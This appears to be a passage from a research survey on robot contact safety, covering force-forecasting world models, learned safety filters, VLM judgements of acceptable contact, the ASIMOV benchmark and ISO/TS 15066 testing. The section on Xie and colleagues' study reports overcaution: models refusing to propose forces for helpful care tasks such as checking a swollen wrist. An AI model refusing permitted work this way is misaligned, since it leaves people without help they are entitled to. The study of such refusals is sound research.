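The proposal is more plausible for soft robots, which would be much more fragile than metal ones. Contact forces act equally on both bodies, so a robot with skin weaker than human skin would have a selfish reason to touch people gently. This argument is reasonable for bare contact between similar surfaces, but it fails when the robot holds a screwdriver, because the handle spreads the force over a much larger area of the robot's palm than the tip does on the person's skin.

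According to Science News, Man and Damasio argue that a robot with feelings wouldn't be dangerous if it also had empathy. They propose two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and say that a mandatory link between the robot's feelings and people's feelings would make the robot behave ethically. Science News calls this perhaps a bit optimistic.

Two sets of simulations test part of this answer. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents that had to maintain their own well-being. The experiments compared agents that could observe a partner's internal state with agents whose own state got worse when their partner's did. Agents helped only when their partner's distress affected their own well-being. Those that only looked after themselves didn't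 help, even when they could observe their partner's need.

Suppose that helping lowers an agent's well-being by 1 unit and spares its partner a loss of 3, and that a fraction c of the partner's distress carries over to the agent. The agent gains 3c − 1 by helping, so it should help only if c is greater than one third. If c is zero, the agent has no reason to help, even if it knows its partner's state perfectly. In Vanderelst and Winfield's robots, too, the same predictions led to help or harm depending on how the software scored the outcomes.

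The simulations support the claim that a link to others' distress can produce helpful behaviour, and concern for one's own body wasn't enough in these environments. But the researchers added the link themselves, which weakens the original proposal because concern for others didn't emerge from self-preservation. If engineers have to build in a penalty for other people's distress anyway, they could build the same penalty into a robot that has no vulnerable body.

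A vulnerable body might still help a robot work out what people feel. In another experiment, Yoshida and Man trained agents to infer a partner's internal state from its outward signs of emotion, using the relation between their own states and expressions as a guide. This works if the agent and its partner have similar bodies, so a robot that can take 60 N without damage would judge poorly how 60 N feels on a person's jaw.

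Results from these simple simulated environments don't show how a robot arm with such a link would behave when it pressed on a person. The robot would also need a reliable sign of distress before the injury occurred. A sleeping or heavily sedated patient may not give one, and an object such as a wine glass can't.

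## Predicting what a contact will do

A penalty for damage gives a robot a reason to be careful, but the robot also has to know which of its possible actions would do damage, preferably before it touches anything. A world model could supply that knowledge. It is a learned model that takes the current observation and a candidate action and predicts what will happen next. A robot could use one to plan as follows:

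1. Propose several actions.
2. Forecast the result of each.
3. Give each forecast a cost, which is higher for worse results.
4. Start the cheapest action, observe what happens and plan again.

Suppose a robot has to put a box on a shelf, and a wine glass is in the way. Pushing the box straight in takes 3 seconds, with a predicted 10% chance of breaking the glass. Moving the glass first takes 12 seconds and lowers the chance to 0.1%. If the robot minimizes only time, it pushes. If it also treats a broken glass as equivalent to 200 extra seconds, the expected total is 3 + 0.1 × 200 = 23 seconds for pushing and 12 + 0.001 × 200 = 12.2 seconds for moving the glass first, so the robot moves the glass.

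### Force, motion and damage

The next force reading is the easiest thing for a robot to learn to predict, because the sensor measures the correct value a moment later. Every demonstration recorded with a force sensor therefore provides training data.

An object's motion or deformation is harder to predict because it depends on weight, friction and stiffness, which a camera can't measure directly. Later images usually do show the outcome.

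Lasting damage is even harder to predict because it is rare and may be hidden or delayed. In *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, Beveridge and Nayar (2026) needed special lighting to find bruises under an apple's skin, and photographed a banana a day after the grasp to see the bruise. Simulators can generate damage labels, as OopsieVerse does, but Balaji and colleagues note that specialised fracture simulators need more detailed material data than robotics simulators provide.

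An accurate forecast of one of these does not provide the others.

### FAWAM: forecasting the force

He, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FAWAM*, built a policy that predicts the force its own actions will meet. It works in three stages.

1. A video model learns to predict upcoming camera images, in compressed form, from recent images and the instruction.
2. The researchers freeze the video model and train a second network on its features, the robot's joint readings and the last half-second of wrist-force readings. This network outputs a block of actions together with the wrench it expects at each step. It learns both by flow matching, and errors in the wrench count as much as errors in the actions.
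3. While the arm carries out the block, a small correction network compares the measured wrench with the predicted one ten times a second. It outputs a change to the remaining actions and a score for whether a change is needed. The software applies the change only if the score exceeds 0.8.

The main network runs only once a second, so the robot needs the third stage to react within a block. If the robot expected 8 N on a whiteboard but measures 15 N, the board is probably closer than expected and the robot should pull the eraser back.

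To train the correction network, operators watched the policy run in 20 episodes per task and took over through a force-feedback arm when the contact went wrong. The network learned to reproduce the difference between the operators' commands and the policy's, and to make no correction where nobody had intervened.

He and colleagues tested the system on erasing a whiteboard, peeling a cucumber, pivoting a box and wiping a vase, with 20 trials per task.

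| Policy | Trained on human corrections | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Act (the same video model, no force) | No | 48.75% |
| ForceVLA | No | 63.75% |
| TA-VLA | No | 63.75% |
| FAWAM without the correction network | No | 73.75% |
| TA-VLA with a correction network | Yes | 76.25% |
| FAWAM | Yes | 85.0% |

FAWAM's 85.0% is 36.25 points above the best vision-only policy and 21.25 points above the best existing force-aware policies, but those policies had no human corrections to learn from. When TA-VLA received the same number of corrections as FAWAM, the gap shrank to 8.75 points, or 7 trials out of 80, which could be due to chance.

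The effect of forecasting is clearer in tests where the researchers added one component at a time. Giving GE-Act the force readings as input raised its success rate from 48.75% to 56.25%, and also training it to predict the wrench raised the rate to 73.75%. The correction network helped most when something moved during the trial, such as when someone tilted the board. Under those conditions, the robot succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with corrections and 3 of 20 without.

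FAWAM's contact forecast covers only the wrench, meaning force and torque. Its video model predicts how the scene will look, and therefore how objects will move, but it doesn't use force data. This is because, according to He and colleagues, large video datasets with matching force recordings don't exist.

Like ForceVLA2's target wrench, the forecast only reflects the force the demonstrators used, so it also doesn't warn of harm. A mismatch between the predicted and measured force could still be useful around people. If a hand were under the eraser, the force would rise earlier than predicted, and the correction network might make the robot back off, though too late to reduce the first peak. The experiments didn't include this case.

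### ForceLDM: force and motion together

Tang and colleagues argue that a policy shouldn't have to predict every pixel or every small change in a force sensor's reading, since most of that detail is irrelevant to the next action. Their ForceLDM uses two networks during training, a teacher and a student.

1. The teacher receives the current observation and also what happened next in the recording. This consists of the force readings for the following 32 steps and an optical-flow image, which shows how far and in which direction each pixel moved over that time.
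2. The software compresses this information into 17 tokens, one for force and 16 for motion. The teacher learns to output the demonstrated actions, which encourages it to keep whatever parts of the future are useful for acting.
3. The student receives only the current observation, including recent force readings, and learns to output the same actions. An additional loss compares 17 of its internal vectors with the teacher's, at three layers of the network. For each pair the loss is 1 − cosine similarity, which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction.
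4. Partway through training, the software starts adding noise to the student's 17 input vectors to keep it from memorising the demonstrations.
5. The robot runs only the student.

The student therefore has to use current information to infer what the teacher could read from the recording. Across five tasks, the student succeeded 87.1% of the time. Seer, a policy that learns to predict future camera images, succeeded 72.2% of the time after the researchers also gave it force readings. In unfamiliar conditions, such as a partly blocked camera or a new USB plug, the student succeeded 68.9% of the time and Seer 48.9%.

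Force and motion information both improved the success rate. On three tasks, it was 68% when the teacher received only future force, 70.7% when it received only optical flow, and 90.7% when it received both. A version that predicted the signals directly, instead of matching the teacher's compressed version, had a success rate of 62.1%, compared with 85.1% for the full system.

ForceLDM thus forecasts both force and motion, but only implicitly. To find out what the student had learned, the researchers froze it and trained small networks to read the predicted force and flow from its internal vectors. During a USB insertion, the predicted force followed the main changes in the measured force, but was smoother and differed in value. This may be accurate enough to guide a plug into a socket, but it would be less useful for checking an injury limit, because a smooth forecast can miss a short peak.

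Both systems learned what usually follows the action a demonstrator chose, and ForceLDM's demonstrators recorded only successes. To plan how to avoid damage, a robot also needs to know what would follow from a bad action. Neither system proposes several actions and rejects those with bad results.

### When a spill becomes unavoidable

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model to reject actions. Engineers usually specify the equations of motion and the forbidden states for a reachability analysis by hand, which is practical for collisions but not for candy sliding out of a soft bag. In this paper, the robot learns both from examples.

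1. A world model compresses the camera images and joint readings into a latent state, a long list of numbers, and learns to predict the next latent state for any given action.
2. People label the recorded images that show a failure, such as candy on the table. A classifier learns to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
3. Reinforcement learning estimates a value V(z), which is the worst score the robot will encounter if it does its best to avoid failure from now on:

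   V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V that any action can reach in the next step

4. A safety policy learns to choose the action with the highest V.
5. When the robot is working, the world model predicts the state that the next proposed action would lead to. If V is too low there, the safety policy's action replaces the proposed one.

Suppose the robot has jerked the bag upward, but nothing has fallen out yet, so the classifier's score is 0.6. Lowering the bag would lead to a state with a value of −0.2, and holding it still would lead to −0.5. The value of the present state is −0.2, the smaller of its score and the better of those two values. A spill is now unavoidable, although the current image looks fine. The filter has to intervene at least one step earlier, while some action still leads to a positive value.

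The reinforcement learning takes place entirely inside the world model, so this stage doesn't spill real candy, but collecting the data does. For the hardware experiment, the researchers recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 sequences in which an operator picked up an open bag of Skittles without a spill, and 150 in which the operator spilled some.

They then deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by the closed end while a hidden seal kept the candy in. With an open bag, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of it. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. The filter didn't worsen the results of a good policy, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it. The filter also overrode a human operator who pulled the bag up sharply by the closed end,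 but let the operator lift it by the open end.

Of these systems, this one comes closest to forecasting lasting damage, because its classifier labels outcomes instead of forces. The same method could cover broken glasses if the recordings included them. This form of the filter handles only one kind of failure, and adding a new kind requires recomputing V. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a version that accepts an image of the failure while the robot is in use.

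The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and more papery. With one, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the old one, while the part that predicts motion had not learned how a stiffer bag behaves.

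### Squeezing before gripping

A robot could discover that a bag is stiff by touching it. *PhysCaP* (2026) describes a robot that closes its gripper in small steps to measure an object's stiffness, which the software sorts into five levels from "ultra-soft" to "rigid". Friction inside the gripper can look like contact, so the jaws first open slightly to check that the force drops. *Probe-to-Grasp Manipulation Using Self-Sensing Pneumatic Variable-Stiffness Joints* (2026) describes a gripper that probes a fruit to choose where to hold it. The gripper tests a banana at ten places along its length and grasps the firmest to avoid damaging the ripe parts.

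Stiffness is a poor guide to fragility. An eggshell is stiffer than a rubber ball but much easier to break. *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (Han, 2026) sets the first grip force by stiffness, so a more rigid object gets a firmer grip, which makes sense for a rock but could crush an egg. For example, if the gripper registers contact at 1 N and can exert up to 21 N, an object halfway up the expected range of stiffness gets 11 N.

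The robot then tests for the object's actual limits. It lifts the object and relaxes its grip until the object begins to slip, which gives the minimum force. Next it slowly tightens its grip toward a provisional maximum. If the measured force falls behind the commanded force, the object is giving way, and the software records that force as the limit. Han reports that the robot can handle objects from raw tofu to rocks. But the test may damage the object because it finds the upper limit by reaching it, so it could not be used on a finger. Han notes that cardboard and thin aluminium resist like a spring up to a point and then deform permanently.

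Beveridge and Nayar avoid the question of fragility by using as little force as possible. An object stays in the gripper if

μ × F + τ × A ≥ weight

where F is the grip force, μ is the coefficient of friction, A is the contact area and τ measures how strongly the two surfaces resist sliding over each unit of that area. If an object weighs 2 N, μ is 0.5 and the contact-area term contributes 0.5 N, the robot needs (2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3 N.

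The robot first recognises the kind of fruit or vegetable, which gives a range of likely properties. Tactile images then show how far the surface gives way as the fingers close, and any stretching and slip as the arm lifts. A network trained on 200,000 simulated grasps uses these signals to update its estimates of the properties, without a separate probing stage that would slow the robot down. The controller adjusts the force 250 times a second.

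On 29 real fruits and vegetables, the adaptive method more than halved the excess force compared with fixed settings. In simulation, a constant 3 N per jaw exceeded the necessary force by 2.07 N on average, compared with 0.21 N for the adaptive method. Using the average properties of each kind of fruit did almost as well, at 0.22 N, but dropped more items, succeeding in 89% of grasps compared with 95% for the adaptive method. Adding a safety margin raised the adaptive method's success rate to 99% but nearly tripled its excess force.

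Beveridge and Nayar measured excess force as a stand-in for damage. They checked only a few items for bruises, and their method left no visible damage on those. These are solid results for picking up produce, but the minimum force needed to lift an object may still damage it, as with a heavy, overripe melon. The approach also has no obvious equivalent for wiping or pushing, where the task determines how much force is needed.

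### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* combines these pieces into a general design. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of proposed actions, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost has two parts. An "intrinsic cost", which engineers build in and training can't change, measures immediate discomfort, much as pain does. A critic learns to predict how high that cost will be later.

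A fixed cost function is appealing for contact safety because the robot couldn't learn to remove the penalty for breaking a glass. But the function has to detect a broken glass in the world model's forecast, and the design doesn't include a method for writing a term that does this for everything in a kitchen.

Researchers have since built parts of it. DINO-WM, a world model that LeCun helped develop, predicts features of future images instead of the images. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, uses a similar approach to control real robot arms. Both choose actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. Like an ordinary benchmark score, this measure of resemblance doesn't count damage done along the way.

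The Skittles filter, which uses DINO-WM as its world model, comes closer to the full design. Its failure classifier acts as the fixed cost and its value V as the critic. But the classifier is a neural network trained on labelled images, so the cost is fixed only while the robot works.

### Rare failures and wrong forecasts

Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include failures. Such data is easy to collect when a failure is a spilled bag of candy, and 150 spills do little harm. But if a careful robot breaks one wine glass in 1,000 grasps, collecting 150 breakages by accident would take about 150,000 grasps, and nobody would deliberately injure people's fingers to collect data. Simulated damage could supply some of the missing data if the simulated objects break as real ones do.

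Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, a car's world model had learned from recordings that contained no right turns, so the filter classified a position as unsafe whenever avoiding the obstacle required turning right.

More data doesn't help if the latent state omits the relevant fact. According to *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a central assumption of latent safety filters is that the latent state contains the features that matter for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, in which case the filter has to treat them alike. For example, a cup with a hairline crack may look the same to the camera as an intact one. The filter will then either allow a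 grip that breaks the cracked cup or forbid a grip that the intact cup would survive.

Some newer filters try to allow for errors in their predictions. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one the robot then observes. When recent predictions have been poor, it considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. The paper also describes an earlier method, UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar latent states as unsafe. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a filter against deliberate disturbances to the predictions and tests it on simulated pouring.

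This kind of caution would probably have helped with the M&M's bags. But many objects in homes are unfamiliar, and a robot that treated them all as dangerous would get little done. A filter that learns from its prediction errors also has to make some before it improves, and the first may break a fragile object such as an egg.

An accurate prediction helps prevent harm only if the robot's objective gives it enough weight. In another simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The policy had learned inside a world model, with a penalty for toppling a block and a reward the researchers had tuned. It still toppled at least one block in 36% of 50 runs, because it had learned to lift the block even if it incurred the penalty. The latent safety filter reduced this to 20%. Another filter, which estimated the risk of failure,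 reached 22% only with a setting so strict that the robot left 70% of the runs unfinished.

The shelf example has the same weakness. With a penalty of w seconds for a broken glass, the expected total is 3 + 0.1w seconds for pushing and 12 + 0.001w seconds for moving the glass. The robot therefore pushes whenever w is below about 91 seconds, no matter how accurate its forecast is. If a person's hand were at risk instead of a glass, a filter that rejects the push would be better than any penalty.

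## Asking vision-language models which contacts are acceptable

A robot has to recognise what it is about to touch, such as a hand or a glass, and estimate how much contact it can take before it can reject a dangerous push. A world model learns this only from failures in its training data. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, might provide the same judgement without the robot having to break anything, because people have written so much about what breaks. Recipes, packing instructions and injury reports describe how eggs crack and how delicate necks are. An engineer can show a VLM a photograph of a kitchen counter and ask which objects the robot's arm may brush against.

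Researchers have asked VLMs to rate objects, to write rules about motion, and to propose the force itself.

### IMPACT: from ratings to a path

A robot reaching into a crowded cupboard may have no path that avoids every object. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the arm push some objects aside and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which ones.

1. Cameras photograph the scene, and software outlines and numbers the objects.
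2. GPT-4o receives the numbered picture, a list of the objects and some general principles about tolerance to contact. It rates each object from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for objects that tolerate less contact. In one scene it gave a toy bear 3 and a wine glass 8. The target object gets −1, which attracts the planner.
3. The software builds a three-dimensional grid of these ratings and flattens it into a map seen from above. The arm may push objects rated 5 or lower.
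4. Pushing a toy bear is a bad idea if there is a glass behind it. At each point on the edge of a pushable object, the software samples pushes of slightly different lengths and angles and checks what the object would run into. It combines the results into a safety score s between 0 and 1, giving more weight to likelier outcomes, and updates the map:

   map cost = α × rating + (1 − α) × (10 − 10s)

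5. A planner searches for the cheapest sequence of moves, rotations and pushes that reaches the target. A move costs its distance, a rotation costs 1.8, and a push costs 8 + 10 × map cost. There are extra penalties for placing the gripper close to fragile objects. The planner keeps track of where each pushed object ends up.
6. The arm follows the finished path without checking the scene again.

Suppose α is 0.5. Pushing the bear into empty space, with a safety score of 0.9, has a map cost of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so the push has a cost of 28. Pushing it toward the glass, with a score of 0.2, has a map cost of 5.5, so the push has a cost of 63. The planner would take a much longer detour to avoid the second push than to avoid the first.

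Ling and colleagues tested the planner in 20 simulated scenes:

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Avoids all contact | 15.75% |
| Uses GPT-4o's ratings but ignores the direction of pushes | 57.5% |
| IMPACT with every object rated 0 | 65% |
| IMPACT | 73.75% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing contact at all. Taking the direction of pushes into account added about 16 points, and GPT-4o's ratings added about 9. On a real Franka arm, IMPACT succeeded 61% of the time in ten scenes. An earlier method, which requires a user to specify what the arm may touch, succeeded 49% of the time with objects it had been trained on and 40% with new ones. In a separate comparison, 25 people watched pairs of videos without knowing which method produced each one, and preferred IMPACT's paths in more of the real scenes.

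The arm sometimes got stuck on the toy bear or turned its gripper too late and hit a bottle. GPT-4o's ratings also sometimes differed from what people would have preferred.

The success rate is partly circular because GPT-4o's ratings were used both to plan the paths and to score them. To succeed, a path had to reach the target while touching objects whose ratings added up to less than 10. Contact also had to last less than 100 seconds. The one or two objects that a person had marked as unsafe to touch had to move less than 10 cm, so a path that nudged the wine glass by 9 cm could count as a success.

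Ling and colleagues didn't measure force. The ratings affect where the arm goes but not how hard it presses, which still depends on the controller's stiffness and the position error. Even a correct rating for the bear wouldn't limit the force on a hand hidden behind it.

### Turning common sense into limits on motion

A robot shouldn't carry a cup of water over a laptop, even if nothing is in the way. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls such rules semantic constraints and uses a semantic safety filter to enforce them on commands from a human operator or a learned policy.

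The filter's software first builds a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images. It then asks GPT-4o, in text, about the object in the gripper and each object around it. It repeats the questions about positions several times and takes the majority answer. It converts the answers into limits on the arm's motion:

- **Position.** If the cup must not be above the laptop, the software fits a rounded shape to the laptop and extends it upward beyond the robot's reach. A control barrier function keeps the gripper out of that region.
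- **Caution.** If the robot should be careful near the laptop, the filter makes it approach the forbidden region more slowly. In one demonstration, the cautious setting cut the permitted approach rate to a quarter.
- **Orientation.** If the cup must stay upright, the filter penalises rotation. The researchers didn't make this a strict limit because it could have conflicted with the other constraints and left the filter with no permissible command.

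The cup can therefore still tilt, since the mathematical guarantee covers position but not orientation.

Operators steered the arm along 40 paths with each version of the filter. When they carried a cup of water near a laptop and books, their unfiltered commands violated a constraint 59% of the time. A filter that prevented only collisions reduced this to 42%, and the semantic filter reduced it to zero. In a real kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

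The zero means the robot obeyed the rules GPT-4o produced, but it doesn't show that the rules were right. To test the rules, the researchers wrote more than 50 correct constraints and compared GPT-4o's answers with them. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, GPT-4o identified 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. When they asked for all the constraints at once, these figures fell to 78% and 29%.

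This is a reasonable balance for a safety filter, because an unnecessary rule usually only wastes time, while a missing rule may ruin a laptop. But Brunke and colleagues adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the prompt may be less accurate in an unfamiliar kitchen. The filter also assumes that nothing moves except what the robot is carrying.

None of the filter's constraints limits grip force, so although it can keep a lit candle from passing below a balloon, it can't stop the gripper from squeezing the balloon until it bursts.

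Other systems apply a model's judgement at different stages. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists RoboGuard, which checks a robot's written plan against rules for the situation, and RoboSafe, which checks each proposed action together with recent ones. CORE marks unsafe regions in the camera image and filters the controller's commands. A check on the written plan could catch an instruction to microwave a metal cup, but it would miss a grip that is too tight, because the plan doesn't specify grip force.

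### Asking for the force itself

A VLM can also propose a force directly. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, asked three models from early 2025 to do this for tasks on a human body. Some of the tasks were helpful, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist, and others would have injured the same parts of the body. The models had to propose a wrench in 1,800 queries and a grip force in another 360. Half of the queries included an instruction not to harm people, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. No robot carried out the plans.

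| Share of queries that produced a force | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful wrench | 53% | 19% |
| Helpful wrench | 50% | about 38% |
| Harmful grip | 67% | 1.7% |
| Helpful grip | 91% | 45% |

Without the instruction, the models proposed a wrench about as often for harmful tasks as for helpful ones. With it, they proposed one twice as often for helpful tasks as for harmful ones. The instruction therefore made the models more selective, but it also eliminated about a quarter of the wrenches and half of the grips proposed for helpful tasks.

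The models varied widely around these averages. After the researchers added the instruction, GPT-4.1 Mini still proposed a force for every helpful grip, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer proposed a force for any of them. The helpful grips included gently checking a swollen wrist for a fracture, so the refusals weren't limited to tasks that need a lot of force.

These figures measure whether the models proposed a force, not whether that force was appropriate. A wrench counted if its magnitude was greater than 5, an arbitrary threshold with no unit, and a grip counted if its force was above zero, so a massage plan ten times too strong would have counted as helpful. The results are also specific to three older models and one simply worded instruction.

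Still, refusals matter for robots that care for people. Xie and colleagues use the example of caring for older people at night, which commonly involves massage and adjusting the position of the neck or wrists. A robot that refuses all firm contact with a neck would be useless for much of this work. A force limit could instead allow a gentle massage and still prevent a hard squeeze. But someone would have to choose the limit, and a VLM could do this only if it didn't refuse the request and its answer was accurate.

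### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models understand physical danger in a wider range of situations. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which included questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90% on these questions, compared with 49% for random answers.

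The second version is harder. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models available around September 2025 on written scenarios, generated images and short generated videos. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

| Question | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for the three largest models |
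| How would a given action affect the risk? | The same scenarios | 74% correct at best |
| How severe would the likely injury be after the action? | The same scenarios | 66% correct at best |
| Which objects may the robot handle? | 164 images, each with a stated limit | 38.6% to 75% of answers violated the limit |
| When was the last chance to prevent the injury? | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average |

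The models were good at naming a danger described in words, such as poisoning when a three-year-old has a grandparent's pill in his mouth. They were worse at predicting how an action would affect the danger. In the image tasks, a model might be told that each of the robot's arms can lift 10 kg and asked to point to objects the robot can safely lift, which requires estimating their weight by sight. The models made some of their most frequent errors on limits involving the gripper's shape and type.

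Training can close part of this gap. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 more examples in which it had to check every object against the limit before answering. Its violation rate fell below that of every other model tested. But the extra examples were generated the same way as the test, so the result doesn't show how well the training would carry over to photographs of a real kitchen.

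The timing results are a concern for contact because a robot moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 19 cm in 0.75 seconds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which reviews benchmarks for robots directed by a general-purpose model, notes that the tests of timely intervention don't yet measure the full delay on a physical robot.

Newer models are better. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that plans a robot's work and delegates the movements to a VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it outperforms its predecessor and other leading models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They also report that it stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. On a test of identifying exactly when an event occurs, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average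 error was 0.96 seconds.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. These abilities are useful, but a robot can make all of these decisions correctly and still grip too hard.

Google DeepMind doesn't present these models as safety devices. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using them in safety-critical work, including healthcare. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as a research feature that "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

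### Unsafe plans and unequal recognition

Results also depend heavily on which model directs the robot. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark for robots whose plans and actions come from a general-purpose model, and reports harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92% across six models. The paper proposes a three-checkpoint safety layer that can be added to almost any such robot. The planner and the checkpoints all use the same safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past all of them.

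A good average score can also hide worse protection for some groups of people. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt and colleagues assess language models for discrimination and safety on robot tasks such as rescue, help at home and keeping a suitable distance from people. They build on an earlier study by Hundt's group, in which an existing robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. If a robot used such an algorithm to decide when to apply the force limits for people, Black people would get less protection. Tests of contact judgement therefore need to report results for each group as well as the average.

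### Does a model need to have felt a force?

One view is that knowledge from text is enough to rank contacts. IMPACT's planner could favor pushing the bear over the wine glass without an estimate of how many newtons the glass can withstand. Text also contains many measured values, such as material strengths and the force limits in safety standards. An engineer can copy 140 N from ISO/TS 15066 into a robot's settings without ever having felt that force. If a VLM reliably distinguished damaging contacts from harmless ones, it would have a model of harm, however it learned to do so.

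Knowledge about kinds of objects can help a lot. Beveridge and Nayar's simulated gripper did well relying on the average properties of each kind of fruit, though adapting by touch worked better.

The opposing view is that a VLM's knowledge of force is ungrounded because the model has never pressed on anything and observed the result. Xie and colleagues say that people learn to apply force through long physical and social experience. They think a model's first estimate for a complex contact is unlikely to be correct, and they argue that robots have to improve their skills through physical feedback. Text describes typical eggs and wrists, but the egg a robot handles may be cracked, and the wrist may be sprained.

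Xie and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the models' estimates. When they added an instruction not to harm people, the average wrench that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed for helpful tasks nearly doubled, from 9.4 to 18.5. The model may have stopped answering requests that called for less force, which would raise the average without changing any individual estimate. But if the estimates did change, they depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the body in the picture.

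Models score lower on ASIMOV when judging actions than when naming injuries, which is also consistent with a lack of grounding. This doesn't prove that they lack it, because the questions about actions may be harder, and the improvement after 200 examples came from labelled pictures rather than touch.

The two views conflict less if we treat ranking contacts and choosing a force as separate abilities. Suppose four objects break at 5, 30, 60 and 200 N, and a model proposes limits of 20, 40, 90 and 300 N. The model ranks the objects correctly, but a robot that pressed up to these limits would break all four. Such a model could help IMPACT choose a path, but it couldn't set a gripper's force or supply damage thresholds for a simulator such as OopsieVerse.

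Comparing a VLM's proposed forces with measured breaking forces would test whether it can rank objects by how much force they withstand and whether it can estimate that force. Researchers could photograph a few hundred objects and ask the VLM how hard a gripper with flat pads of a given size may squeeze each one. They could then squeeze the objects in a testing machine until they broke, and score the ranking separately from the force estimates. The VLM would have to do better than a table of average breaking forces for each kind of object.

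The most informative objects would be ones that look misleading, such as a stone egg or a cup with a hairline crack. Researchers could also replace the flat pads with a screwdriver tip. A model that accounts for pressure should then output a much lower force for the same object.

A further test could show what the model lacked. If adding a few measured examples to the prompt corrected its numbers for new objects, it needed only calibration, which engineers could supply. If its numbers stayed wrong until the robot first squeezed each object gently, it needed information from touch.

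For contact with people, researchers could compare a model's answers with existing pain measurements, such as the Magdeburg group's limits for 29 points on the body. But the published values may be in the model's training data, so unpublished measurements would be a better test. This is particularly true for children and frail older people, because a model that had memorised the limits for healthy adults might give the same limits for these groups.

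A robot can use a VLM's estimates before anyone has settled this question if its force limit is always the lower of the VLM's estimate and a fixed limit set by engineers. If the fixed limit is 20 N and the VLM outputs 5 N for a ripe tomato, the robot's limit is 5 N. If the VLM misidentifies the tomato as a billiard ball and outputs 60 N, the robot's limit is 20 N. That much force may still split the tomato, but the limit is no higher than it would have been without the VLM.

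## Certifying and deploying robots whose behaviour is learned

Installers need to test even a well-chosen force limit on the finished machine, because the gripper, the object it holds and the surroundings all affect how hard a contact is. They do this with a measuring device before people start working beside the robot, but retraining a learned policy can change the robot's motions after the test.

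### Measuring one application

The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes how such a test works.

1. A specialist visits the site and works with the company to identify the most critical points where the robot could hit or trap someone.
2. The specialist tests the complete application, meaning the robot with its actual tool and workpiece, using a device that imitates the elasticity of the human body.
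3. The specialist compares the measured force and pressure with the limits in ISO/TS 15066. If a value is too high, the institute can advise on changes to the design.
4. The results go into the technical file behind the CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law.

The measurements follow the ISO specification *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (2023). It has separate procedures for impacts and for pinching or crushing, and it leaves out friction, shearing and falls. It covers professional use only, though testers may use its methods for consumer and medical robots. It doesn't specify how to identify contact hazards, so a separate risk assessment determines which contacts to test.

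Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg packs jars into a carton and could trap a hand only against the carton's rim. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s there, the spring model predicts a peak force of 137 N, just under the 140 N limit for sustained contact. If the force measured with the device is also within the limit and the pressure is acceptable, the application passes. The result applies only to that path, speed, carton and type of jar.

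### Why only an application can be collaborative

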